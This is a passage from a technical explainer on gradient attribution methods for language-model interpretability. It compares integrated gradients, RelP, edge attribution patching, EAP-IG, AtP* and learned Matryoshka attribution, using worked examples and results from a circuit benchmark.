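With those parts frozen, the model behaves like a linear function around the input. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that IG and RelP agree on linear functions, since the gradient is constant. The half rule comes from the same formula as before, because a product of two numbers has degree 2 and IG from a zero baseline is therefore Gradient × Input divided by 2. Without the half rule, each factor would receive the whole product, and the total would double at every gate.

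A gated layer of the sort found in Llama models multiplies SiLU(u) by v, where SiLU(u) = u × sigmoid(u). With u = 2 and v = 3, sigmoid(2) is 0.881, SiLU(2) is 1.762 and the output is 5.28. The slope of SiLU at 2 is 1.091, slightly more than 1. For a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

| Method | u | v | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact IG | 2.94 | 2.34 | 5.28 |
| Gradient × Input | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
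| RelP | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |

RelP holds the factor 0.881 constant and gives u and v each half of 2 × 0.881 × 3. The sum is right, and both attributions are within 13% of the exact ones. The error arises because the factor actually grows from 0.5 to 0.881 along the path, which makes the exact attribution larger for u than for v.

### When the baseline is another prompt

Activation patching usually compares two real prompts, so the baseline activations aren't zero. RelP then multiplies the difference between the activations by a coefficient that it computes on the original prompt alone. For a single SiLU whose input is 2 on the original prompt and −1 on the other, the output changes by 2.03. The three approximations use different slopes:

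| Method | Slope | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × Input | 1.091 | 3.27 |
| RelP | 0.881 | 2.64 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.677 | 2.03 |

With only one input, DeepLIFT is exact by construction. RelP overestimates the change by 30% because it uses 0.881, the average slope between 0 and 2, although the activation started at −1. Arora and colleagues prove that RelP satisfies completeness when the baseline is zero and bias terms are either absent or given their own shares.

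### Which properties survive

Gradient × Input satisfies implementation invariance, because the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. It also satisfies linearity, the dummy rule and symmetry, but not completeness or sensitivity. DeepLIFT satisfies completeness and therefore sensitivity. RelP satisfies both under the conditions above.

DeepLIFT and RelP lose implementation invariance. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, demonstrate the problem for AttnLRP, a relative of RelP that also splits products equally. A network can compute x₁x₂x₃ as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). At (2, 3, 4), the equal split gives the following attributions:

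| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Exact IG, either order | 8 | 8 | 8 |

RelP's half rule gives the same numbers as the equal split, and it can break the dummy rule. A network that subtracts the second product from the first always returns 0, but the half rule would give its inputs attributions of −6, 0 and 6.

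You and colleagues also tested two small attention networks without a softmax, which had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while IG's agreed perfectly. A trained transformer has a fixed order of operations, so this may matter little for ranking the parts of one model. It matters more when comparing attributions across architectures, since part of the difference may come from how each model arranges its computation.

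Freezing the attention weights also leaves out any effect a word has on the output by changing the scores that the softmax converts to those weights. RelP gives no credit for this effect. AttnLRP passes credit through the softmax using its local slope, but when several large scores are nearly equal, that slope can miss the effect of removing one of them.

You et al. compared the two approaches on BERT, an older language model, by masking each token and recording the change in output. On short film-review sentences, scores from a method that freezes the attention weights correlated at 0.52 with these changes, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Because the frozen method skips both the softmax and the equal split between weights and values, we can't tell from this comparison which of them lowers AttnLRP's correlation on the short sentences.

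### Integrating only through the final readout

If only a small part of the model lies between the quantities being scored and the output, computing the integral takes no further passes through the rest. *IG-Lens* applies this to the last step of a language model, which normalises the final hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the logits to probabilities. The same step can be applied to the hidden state after any layer, and *IG-Lens* uses it to divide the probability of a chosen token among the layers.

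The path starts from an average hidden state and runs in straight segments through the hidden states after successive layers. Each layer gets the integral along the segment that ends at its own hidden state. Because one score covers the whole segment, the fundamental theorem of calculus reduces the integral to a difference between the endpoints:

$$\text{score of layer } L = f(h_L) - f(h_{L-1})$$

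Here h is a hidden state and f is the readout's probability for the chosen token. The method no longer needs gradients or steps inside the segments. It needs one forward pass through the model, plus one readout for each selected layer at each position in the text. The readouts still take memory, since each produces a logit for each of perhaps 128,000 tokens.

In an example with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model names the capital of Vietnam, and its tokeniser splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi". Layer 16 gets 0.59 of the probability of "anoi". For the word "capital" earlier in the answer, 0.96 of the probability is present at layer 12. That figure covers everything the model did up to layer 12, because the example doesn't separate the earlier layers. Layer 14 gets −0.08 for the same word, so it made the word less likely according to the readout.

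*IG-Lens* leaves out what a layer contributes through later layers. An early layer might encode that the question is about Vietnam, and a later one might use this to produce "Hanoi". If the readout can't detect the city in the early hidden state, the early layer gets no credit. The scores also don't divide the probability among input words or the coordinates of a hidden state, which would require an actual integral. The paper proposes testing its scores by removing layers and measuring the drop in probability, but reports no results from this test.

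### Integrating only through the softmax

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a real integral, but only inside one attention head at a time. Its method, ACC++, explains why a head at one token attends to another by dividing the attention scores into contributions from earlier parts of the model, each written along a particular direction that the head reads. The contributions add up exactly to the scores, so the only nonlinear step left is the softmax that converts the scores to attention weights.

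If A is the list of attention weights and s is the token the head attends to, the derivative of Aₛ with respect to the score of token j is Aₛ(1 − Aₛ) when j = s and −AₛAⱼ otherwise. IG averages these derivatives along a path through the scores. Each step requires a few operations per prompt token and no pass through the model, so hundreds of steps take little time.

Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens. One contribution adds 3 to both scores, and another adds 2 to the first token's score only. The first contribution doesn't change the attention weights, because it raises both scores equally, but it looks more important if judged by the first token's score. On a path that starts from equal scores, IG gives the first contribution 0 and the second 0.38, the full rise in the first token's weight from 0.50 to 0.88.

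ACC++ then removes contributions one by one, starting with the highest attribution, and recomputes the attention weight each time until it falls below a threshold. The removed contributions form the explanation. Because the final check uses the true softmax, it doesn't rely on the attributions being accurate. To build a circuit, ACC++ repeats the procedure for attention heads further upstream, using activations from a single forward pass.

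The older version of the method used a linear substitute for the softmax and found much larger circuits. On a task where GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the right name, the average circuit shrank from 205 components to 85 with the newer version, and on Gemma-2 2B from 688 to 87. Franco and colleagues also changed how the method selects contributions, so the integral may account for only part of this reduction.

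The attributions explain which tokens a head attends to but don't measure how much the information it retrieves from them changes the model's answer. ACC++ finds its starting points separately, by looking for components that directly affect the logits of interest. The explanation could therefore miss a component that affects the answer only through later feed-forward layers, without changing any attention weight in the circuit.

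## How well do the approximations work on the internal parts of language models?

Researchers can directly test whether an internal part of a language model matters by activation patching, in which they replace the part's activation with its activation from another prompt and see how the output changes. Patching every part separately takes too long, so they use gradient methods mainly to estimate the results of patching quickly.

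### Activation patching and circuits

Patching starts from two prompts that differ in one respect. To study how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, one can use "The keys on the cabinet" as the clean prompt and "The key on the cabinet" as the corrupted one. A suitable metric is the probability of plural verbs such as "are" minus the probability of singular verbs such as "is". Write L for this metric, or for a loss derived from it, and e for an activation. The effect of patching e is

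$$L\big(\text{clean} \mid \mathrm{do}(e = e_{\text{corr}})\big) - L(\text{clean})$$

where "do" means that the researcher sets the activation by hand.

The activation can be the output of a component, such as an attention head, a feed-forward layer (MLP) or a single neuron. It can also belong to an edge, which is a connection between two components. Each component in a transformer takes as its input the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so each component has an edge to every later one. Patching an edge changes the earlier component's output only for the later component on that edge, while all other components still receive the original output.

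A circuit is a subset of the components and edges proposed as sufficient for a behaviour. To test one, researchers run the model on the clean prompt but give all edges outside the circuit their corrupted activations. If the model still behaves as before, the circuit is faithful. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put the result on a common scale:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

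Here m is the metric with only the circuit intact, and b and b′ are the metric for the whole model on clean and corrupted prompts, respectively. In one of their tasks, GPT-2 small has to choose which of two names completes a sentence. The right name's logit exceeds the other's by 3.80 on clean prompts and by 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a circuit that kept a difference of 3.00 would have a faithfulness of 0.79.

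GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, but 32,491 edges, because each head receives the earlier outputs through three separate inputs (queries, keys and values). Patching every edge on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take more than 32 million forward passes. Neurons are even more numerous. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, which makes about 2.75 million components in a six-token prompt if each neuron is counted separately at each token.

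### One backward pass for every edge

In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates all these effects from the gradient on the clean prompt:

$$L\big(\text{clean} \mid \mathrm{do}(e = e_{\text{corr}})\big) - L(\text{clean}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}(\text{clean})$$

This is Gradient × Input with the corrupted activation as the baseline and the sign reversed. It needs one forward pass on each prompt to get the activations and one backward pass on the clean prompt, regardless of how many activations there are.

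Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(\text{clean})$$

where z_u and z_u′ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L is the gradient with respect to the input of v. The backward pass computes this gradient for every component anyway, so each further edge takes only one multiplication of two vectors. Syed and colleagues averaged the scores over many pairs of prompts and kept the edges with the largest absolute values.

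Edge attribution patching (EAP) was tested against circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. On two of them, EAP separated the circuit's edges from the rest better than ACDC, an automated method that patches edges and removes the unimportant ones. On the third, a version of ACDC did better.

The individual estimates were poor, however. Syed and colleagues computed the true patching effects for a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The EAP scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in these effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as they should have been. For the edges with the worst overestimates, the effect levelled off as the activation moved from its clean to its corrupted value, so the slope at the clean end was too steep. Recovering a circuit, though, requires only roughly separating important edges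 from unimportant ones. They found that running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the circuit further. They recommend this order, which reserves patching for the edges where the result is in doubt.

### Why the gradient can be exactly zero

Researchers have to design a metric such as "plural minus singular" for each task. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this by comparing the model's whole output distribution before and after patching. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

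Attribution patching fails with this measure because it gives every edge a score of 0. It takes the gradient on the unpatched model, where the two distributions are identical. The divergence is at a smooth minimum there, so its gradient is zero.

Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" the remaining 0.1, and patching an edge makes both equally likely. If q is the probability of "are" after patching, the divergence is

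$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{q} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{1 - q}$$

which is 0.37 at q = 0.5. Its slope is −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q). At q = 0.9 the two terms cancel, but at q = 0.7 the slope is −0.95, so a gradient taken partway to the corrupted prompt would detect the edge.

### EAP-IG and its step count

Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings x of the clean prompt with the embeddings x′ of the corrupted one, and averages the gradient over m blends:

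$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)$$

With m = 1, this is EAP. With KL divergence, the last of the m gradients is always zero, so only four of the gradients in a five-step run are informative.

Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small. They built each circuit by starting from the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that led into a component already included. They wanted circuits with 1 to 2% of the model's edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They also built circuits from true patching effects, to see how well either method could do without approximation error.

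| Task | Prompts | Faithfulness of the circuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the right one of two names | 1,000 | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6; patching quickly exceeds 0.8 |
| Follow a gender stereotype about a job | 986 | all exceed 0.8; patching is ahead up to 500 edges |
| Give an end year later than the start year | 1,000 | EAP-IG is ahead of EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Name the country of a capital | 190 | EAP-IG is ahead of EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
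| Make the verb agree with its subject | 2,000 | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG does not |
| Name the category of a thing | 198 | at 2,000 edges, EAP is near 0.5 and EAP-IG with KL near 1 |

EAP failed on verb agreement largely because it gave a low score to the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP, an edge the circuit needs. Many of the attention heads it selected also had no incoming edges in the circuit, so they received only corrupted activations, and Hanna and colleagues removed those heads. This left the circuits with 100 and 200 edges with no edges at all.

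EAP-IG's good result on naming categories may be misleading, because the circuits found using true patching effects did not reach a faithfulness near 1 on this task. Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG may have left out components that lower the model's performance, which would raise the score without representing the model more accurately.

Hanna and colleagues used five steps throughout, far fewer than the usual 20 to 300 for ordinary IG. On three of the tasks they tried between 2 and 50, and every count above 2 gave circuits of similar faithfulness. They suggest two reasons why so few steps are enough. Selecting edges may not require an accurate integral, and two similar prompts probably produce activations much closer together than a photograph and a black image, so the path between them is shorter.

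A control experiment suggests that even five steps are more than most tasks need. Averaging two gradients, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, did as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement. This is the trapezoidal rule with a single interval. EAP-IG with two steps also uses two gradients but did worse. It computes them at the midpoint and the clean prompt, and doesn't use the gradient at the corrupted prompt.

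Using more steps improved the circuits, but the scores still did not reliably estimate the effects of patching. The difference between the two methods' total errors was small compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the true effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, but EAP ranked the full list of edges better. EAP-IG was more accurate mainly among the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

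Overlap with a known circuit is a poor substitute for the faithfulness test. For the task with two names, the smallest EAP circuit containing 90% of the manual circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0. For the task with years, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 51%.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B with 100 examples per task, leaving out true patching because it took too long. Where the methods differed visibly, EAP-IG was better. Testing the circuits was the slowest part, so halving the number of steps would have saved little time overall.

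### Three versions of IG for internal activations

At least three methods extend IG from inputs to an internal activation y, and they generally give different scores. In the formulas below, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the kth point between the corrupted and the clean input, y′ and y are the activation's values on those two inputs, and F is the output.

Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced in a follow-up to the original method, moves the input along the path and multiplies each gradient by the change in y during that step:

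$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\big(x^{(k)}\big)\,\Big(y\big(x^{(k)}\big) - y\big(x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big)$$

EAP-IG also moves the input, but averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the total change in y:

$$(y - y') \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

The third version, from Marks, Rager and colleagues, leaves the input at the clean prompt and moves the activation itself:

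$$(y - y') \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\Big(x \;\Big|\; \mathrm{do}\big(y = y' + \tfrac{k}{m}(y - y')\big)\Big)$$

All three agree if the output depends linearly on the activations. Conductance and EAP-IG's version also agree if y changes at a constant rate along the path. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora et al.) calls conductance the most principled of the three and describes EAP-IG's version as a misspecified form of it that works if that rate is roughly constant.

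A tiny network shows how far apart they can be. The input x goes from 0 to 1, one component computes a = x, another computes b = x², and the output is a × b. With enough steps for an exact integral, the scores are:

| Method | a | b | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Moving the input, as in EAP-IG | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Moving both activations together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
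| Activation patching (drop in output) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attribution patching (estimated drop) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

EAP-IG's version misses 1/6 of the output because b changes fastest near the clean end, where the gradient with respect to b is also largest. Patching attributes the full output to each component, since setting either one to 0 makes the product 0. The single gradient matches this exactly because the output is linear in each component when the other is fixed. All three versions of IG are further from the patching effects, even with unlimited steps, because they divide the change in output among components that act jointly, whereas patching changes one component at a time and keeps the others at their clean values. This may partly explain why EAP-IG did not consistently estimate patching effects better than EAP.

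If one moves a single activation and holds the others fixed, the integral equals its patching effect exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But this would take several passes for each component, more than patching itself takes. Marks and colleagues therefore move all the activations in a sublayer together, one sublayer at a time. Hanna and colleagues found that this method worked about as well as EAP-IG on their six tasks. They also tested a shortcut from the AutoCircuit software that moves the activations of all layers at once, and it did worse than EAP-IG on every task except the task with two names.

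### AtP* and false negatives

Attribution patching's most damaging error is to give a near-zero score to a component that matters, because a researcher who patches only the top-scoring components will never check it. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied these false negatives in 2024 and proposed AtP*, which corrects two of the causes.

The first cause is saturated attention. Suppose a head compares two tokens and the first token's score is higher by 8, so the softmax gives it a weight of 0.9997. If patching the head's query removes the difference, the weight falls to 0.5. But the slope of the softmax at the clean prompt is only 0.00034, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.0027, which is nearly 190 times too small. AtP* recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. It does this one attention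 layer at a time, without another pass through the whole model.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the gradient gives the correct direct effect, 1.00, but gives −0.98 for an indirect effect that is really −0.60. The estimated total is then 0.02 instead of 0.40, and an important component looks irrelevant. AtP* runs one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute scores from all the passes. The component stands out because it scores 1.00 in the pass that blocks the indirect route, but the average is no longer a direct estimate of the patching effect.

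The table below lists roughly how many passes each method needs for one pair of prompts on GPT-2 small. The last row assumes one round for the embeddings and one for each of the 24 sublayers.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching of every edge | 32,500 | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| Average of the gradients on both prompts | 2 | 2 |
| EAP-IG or conductance, 5 steps | 6 | 5 |
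| AtP* (components only) | 2, plus recomputed attention | 12 |
| Moving the activations of each sublayer, 5 steps | 125 | 125 |

### Scores on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, compares such methods on 12 combinations of model and task. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the one with two names, sums, multiple-choice questions and science questions from a test called ARC. The benchmark plots faithfulness for circuits from 0.1% to 100% of the model's size and summarizes the curve with two numbers. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better, and 0 means circuits of every size behave like the full model.

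Arora and colleagues report CMD for Llama 3.1. They computed the scores for RelP, which changes the rules of the backward pass, and took the other methods' scores from the original benchmark paper.

| Method | Two names | Sums | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
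| The same with IG | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, moving the input | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

On this model, EAP, which uses a single gradient, did at least as well on average as both versions of EAP-IG. On GPT-2 small, by contrast, IG helped on most tasks. Differences of 0.02 in the average may be noise, but the version that moves the activations did clearly worse on the science questions despite needing the most computation. Scoring edges instead of whole components made a much larger difference than adding steps. It cut the average from 0.45 to 0.08 using the same backward pass.

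RelP has the best or joint best score on three tasks in the table, but its average is no better than EAP's, although Arora and colleagues describe it as the best method on the benchmark. They tried RelP's backward pass in both EAP and EAP-IG and reported the better variant, so the RelP row isn't strictly a single-backward-pass result.

In the benchmark's version of EAP-IG, a one-step run takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, whereas the formula in Hanna and colleagues' paper takes it on the clean prompt. This matters when comparing step counts, because two one-step runs can use gradients from opposite ends of the path.

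### Neurons instead of heads

A single backward pass with RelP's rules scored individual neurons better than many-step IG did. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. They scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types. They then tested the resulting circuits on 40 held-out pairs by setting every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation.

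With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing only those neurons almost eliminated the behaviour. IG, which varied the activations and took 10 backward passes, needed more neurons to match these results. RelP also did better when the researchers scored neurons without corrupted sentences, using zero activations as the baseline instead.

Ten steps may have been too few to compute IG's integral accurately, so the result doesn't show that the integral itself is a bad guide to neurons. Arora and colleagues give IG's imprecision in deep models as one reason for switching to RelP. They don't report a run with more steps, such as 100, which could have distinguished numerical error from a real difference between the methods.

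The choice of what to score again mattered more than the attribution method. Arora and colleagues used IG to score both the activations inside each MLP and the MLP's outputs, which are mixtures of those activations. Circuits made from the inner activations were about 100 times smaller at the same faithfulness.

They then scored up to 500,000 connections per example among the top 1,000 neurons. RelP reached a faithfulness above 0.8 with about 100,000 connections, ahead of an IG variant that moved the input in 10 steps. The best results came from blocking the gradient at the neurons in between, so that each score covered only the direct effect of one neuron on another.

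### Learning the scores

Matryoshka attribution, from September 2026, replaces the fixed formula by a short training run. The model's weights stay as they are, and the procedure adjusts one score per component:

1. Set all scores to 0.
2. Draw a pair of prompts and a random number k, which is the number of components to keep.
3. Convert the scores to weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher weights for higher scores.
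4. Run the model while mixing each component's activation with its corrupted value. A weight of 1 leaves the activation alone, and a weight of 0 replaces it completely.
5. Run one backward pass, change the scores so that the mixed model favours the clean answer more strongly, and return to step 2.

Because k varies, the scores have to work for circuits of all sizes. The procedure produces a single ranking that can be cut off at any point.

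Arora and colleagues prove that the first update is closely related to IG. All scores are equal at the start, so with N components every weight is k/N, and the model runs at a point that fraction of the way from the corrupted to the clean state. Averaged over k, the first update with plain gradient descent is proportional to an IG score minus the mean score of all components. The integral gives a point a fraction t along the path the weight 6t(1 − t), which is 1.5 in the middle and 0 at the ends. (A different distribution for k makes the weight equal everywhere.)

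After the first update, the procedure leaves IG's path, because components with high scores stay close to their clean activations while the others move towards their corrupted ones. The gradients then come from a model in which the candidate circuit is mostly intact and the rest is mostly corrupted. This setup resembles the faithfulness test much more closely than a uniform blend of two prompts does, which probably explains much of the improvement over gradient methods.

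For whole components, Matryoshka attribution by default uses 500 examples with one backward pass each. EAP-IG with five steps would take 2,500 backward passes on the same examples. Two older methods also learn which components to keep, but they have to train separately for each circuit size, and covering all sizes took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka attribution.

On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, the edge version had an average CPR score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A faithfulness above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. In the task with two names, for instance, a circuit that raised the difference in logits from 3.80 to 10 would have a faithfulness of 2.6. This can happen when a circuit leaves out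 components that reduce this difference.

The score of 5.6 also limits how well these circuits can do on the other metric. If f is faithfulness at each circuit size p, then

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(p)|\, dp \;\ge\; \Big| 1 - \int_0^1 f(p)\, dp \Big| = |1 - \text{CPR}|$$

An average CPR of 5.6 therefore implies an average CMD of at least 4.6, while a random order had a CMD of 0.74 on Llama. The leaderboard result shows that the method is very good at finding components that promote an answer, but not that the circuits behave like the model. To find circuits that do, a researcher would have to train the scores on a different objective.

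Arora and colleagues recognise that CPR rewards exaggeration and mostly reflects large circuits. They propose a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. By this measure, their method was ahead of IG or close behind it, depending on the kind of component. When they drew small values of k more often, their method moved ahead of IG, but its CPR fell.

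### Do the circuits agree, and do they belong to one behaviour?

If two methods rank the same components differently, at most one ranking can be right about what patching would show. In the Matryoshka experiments, the weaker gradient methods clearly disagreed with the learned scores about MLPs, but not about attention heads. The stronger methods, including one-at-a-time patching, gave rankings similar to the learned ones. When a circuit is found with a single gradient, it is therefore safer to trust its attention heads than its MLPs. The two older learning methods trained separately for each circuit size, but their smaller circuits were nearly always contained in the larger ones.

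Related tasks share components. On Llama, component rankings that Arora and colleagues learned from subtraction also worked well for addition and for calculations with months, and the same two attention heads ranked highly in all three tasks. The more closely the scores for two tasks correlated, the better a ranking from one worked on the other.

Hanna and colleagues had found a weaker link in GPT-2 small. Most circuits had almost no faithfulness on unrelated tasks, as expected if they were task-specific. But the circuits for naming categories and for naming a capital's country shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, while the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger than the others and also worked moderately well on verb agreement and gender stereotypes. A large circuit can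 therefore pass a faithfulness test on a task it was not selected for, so comparisons between tasks should use circuits of similar size.

Arora and colleagues tested specificity by changing the activations of chosen neurons. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if the group had a specific role. Suppressing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

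This is good evidence that some high-scoring neurons do what their labels suggest. It is weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and picked each group's intervention strength from a range of values. The experiment also doesn't test what the other 234 high-scoring neurons do.

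## Can the cost be shared across many inputs?

A circuit usually describes a model's behavior across many prompts. Syed and colleagues, for example, averaged each edge's score over many pairs of prompts before choosing which edges to keep. Nobody looks at the individual scores in such a study, so only their average has to be accurate. Someone who wants to know why a model gave one answer needs an accurate score for that prompt, because errors can't cancel across prompts.

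The average needs far fewer gradients per prompt, but it contains less information. If a word raises the output in half of the prompts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average attribution is 0.

### One random gradient per example

Expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced, is the standard way to save gradients on an average. Their first concern was the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0, even if its blackness matters to the classifier. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), a method for scoring whole datasets, has a similar problem with brain recordings, because a resting brain is rarely at zero activity. Both methods draw baselines from the data and average over them. Expected gradients defines the attribution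 as

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where x′ is a random baseline and α is a random number between 0 and 1. To estimate it, one draws both, computes one gradient at the resulting point, multiplies it by the change in the feature, and averages over many draws. A single draw can be far off, but its expected value is exactly right, because a uniformly random α gives every part of the path the same weight. The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines.

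This saves little computation on a single explanation. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for each image in their attribution maps, and Achara and colleagues used thousands for each question. The saving in computation comes when each draw can use a different example.

Suppose a study averages the attribution of one feature over M examples, with m random points for each. The exact attribution differs between examples, with variance V. For a given example, a single random draw differs from the exact attribution with some variance, and W is the mean of this variance over all examples. Averaging m draws reduces it to W/m, so the estimate for a randomly chosen example has variance V + W/m. Averaging over M independent examples gives

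$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{V + W/m}{M}$$

With a budget of B = Mm gradients, this equals (mV + W)/B, which grows with m. If examples are plentiful, one point per example is therefore best. With V = W = 1 and 1,000 gradients, the results are:

| Points per example | Examples | Variance | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.105 |
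| 50 | 20 | 0.051 | 0.226 |

A gradient on a new example reduces both kinds of variation, while a second gradient on the same example reduces only the noise along the path. Matching the first row with 10 points per example would take 550 examples and 5,500 gradients.

If only 100 examples are available, one gradient per example gives a variance of 0.02, ten give 0.011, and exact integrals give 0.01. If the study concerns only those 100 examples rather than a wider population, V does not contribute to the variance. The variance is then W divided by the total number of gradients, so extra points on the same examples reduce it as much as points on new examples would.

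New examples can also need more computation than new points. In attribution patching, each pair of prompts takes two forward passes before the first gradient. If the preparation for an example takes c₀ and each gradient takes c₁, the best number of points is about

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{W}{V} \cdot \frac{c_0}{c_1}}$$

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so two forward passes take about two thirds as long as computing a gradient. With V = W, the formula gives an optimum of 0.8 points, so one point is still best. If W is ten times V, three points are best, but they save only about 13% compared with one.

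### Baselines from the same dataset

Averaging expected gradients over a dataset gives exactly 0 for every feature if the baselines come from the same dataset as the inputs. Each pair of examples can occur in either order. Swapping the two (with α replaced by 1 − α) leaves the point on the path unchanged but reverses the sign of the change in the feature, so the two products of gradient and change cancel.

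A signed average therefore needs baselines that differ systematically from the inputs. Arora and colleagues meet this condition in their version for language models by using each clean prompt's corrupted partner as its baseline.

### Why fixed points leave a bias

Ordinary IG evaluates the gradient at the same fractions of the path for every example. If the gradient curves have similar shapes, the errors have the same sign and averaging across examples doesn't remove them.

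In the cubic example from the earlier sections, the exact attribution of x₁ is 2, but four equally spaced steps that end at the input give 2.406. The gradient rises along the whole path, so this rule overestimates the attribution of x₁ for any positive input. Applying the rule to a thousand copies of the example would take 4,000 gradients, and the average would still be 2.406. Using one random point on the path for each copy takes 1,000 gradients and gives an average of 2, with a typical error of 0.03.

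If the curves differ enough between examples, some of the errors from fixed points will cancel, but this isn't guaranteed. Few of them probably cancel for photographs, since Swain and Singhi found that the gradients of different images change in similar places.

Shifting the fixed points by a random amount for each example removes the bias. The m points become (k + u)/m for k from 0 to m − 1, where u is a single random number between 0 and 1. Every part of the path is then equally likely to get a point, so the expected value is exact, and the points are still evenly spread. In the cubic example with four points, the typical error for one input is 0.22, compared with 0.45 for four independent random points. This is useful when examples are scarce and each one needs several gradients.

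### A test on circuits

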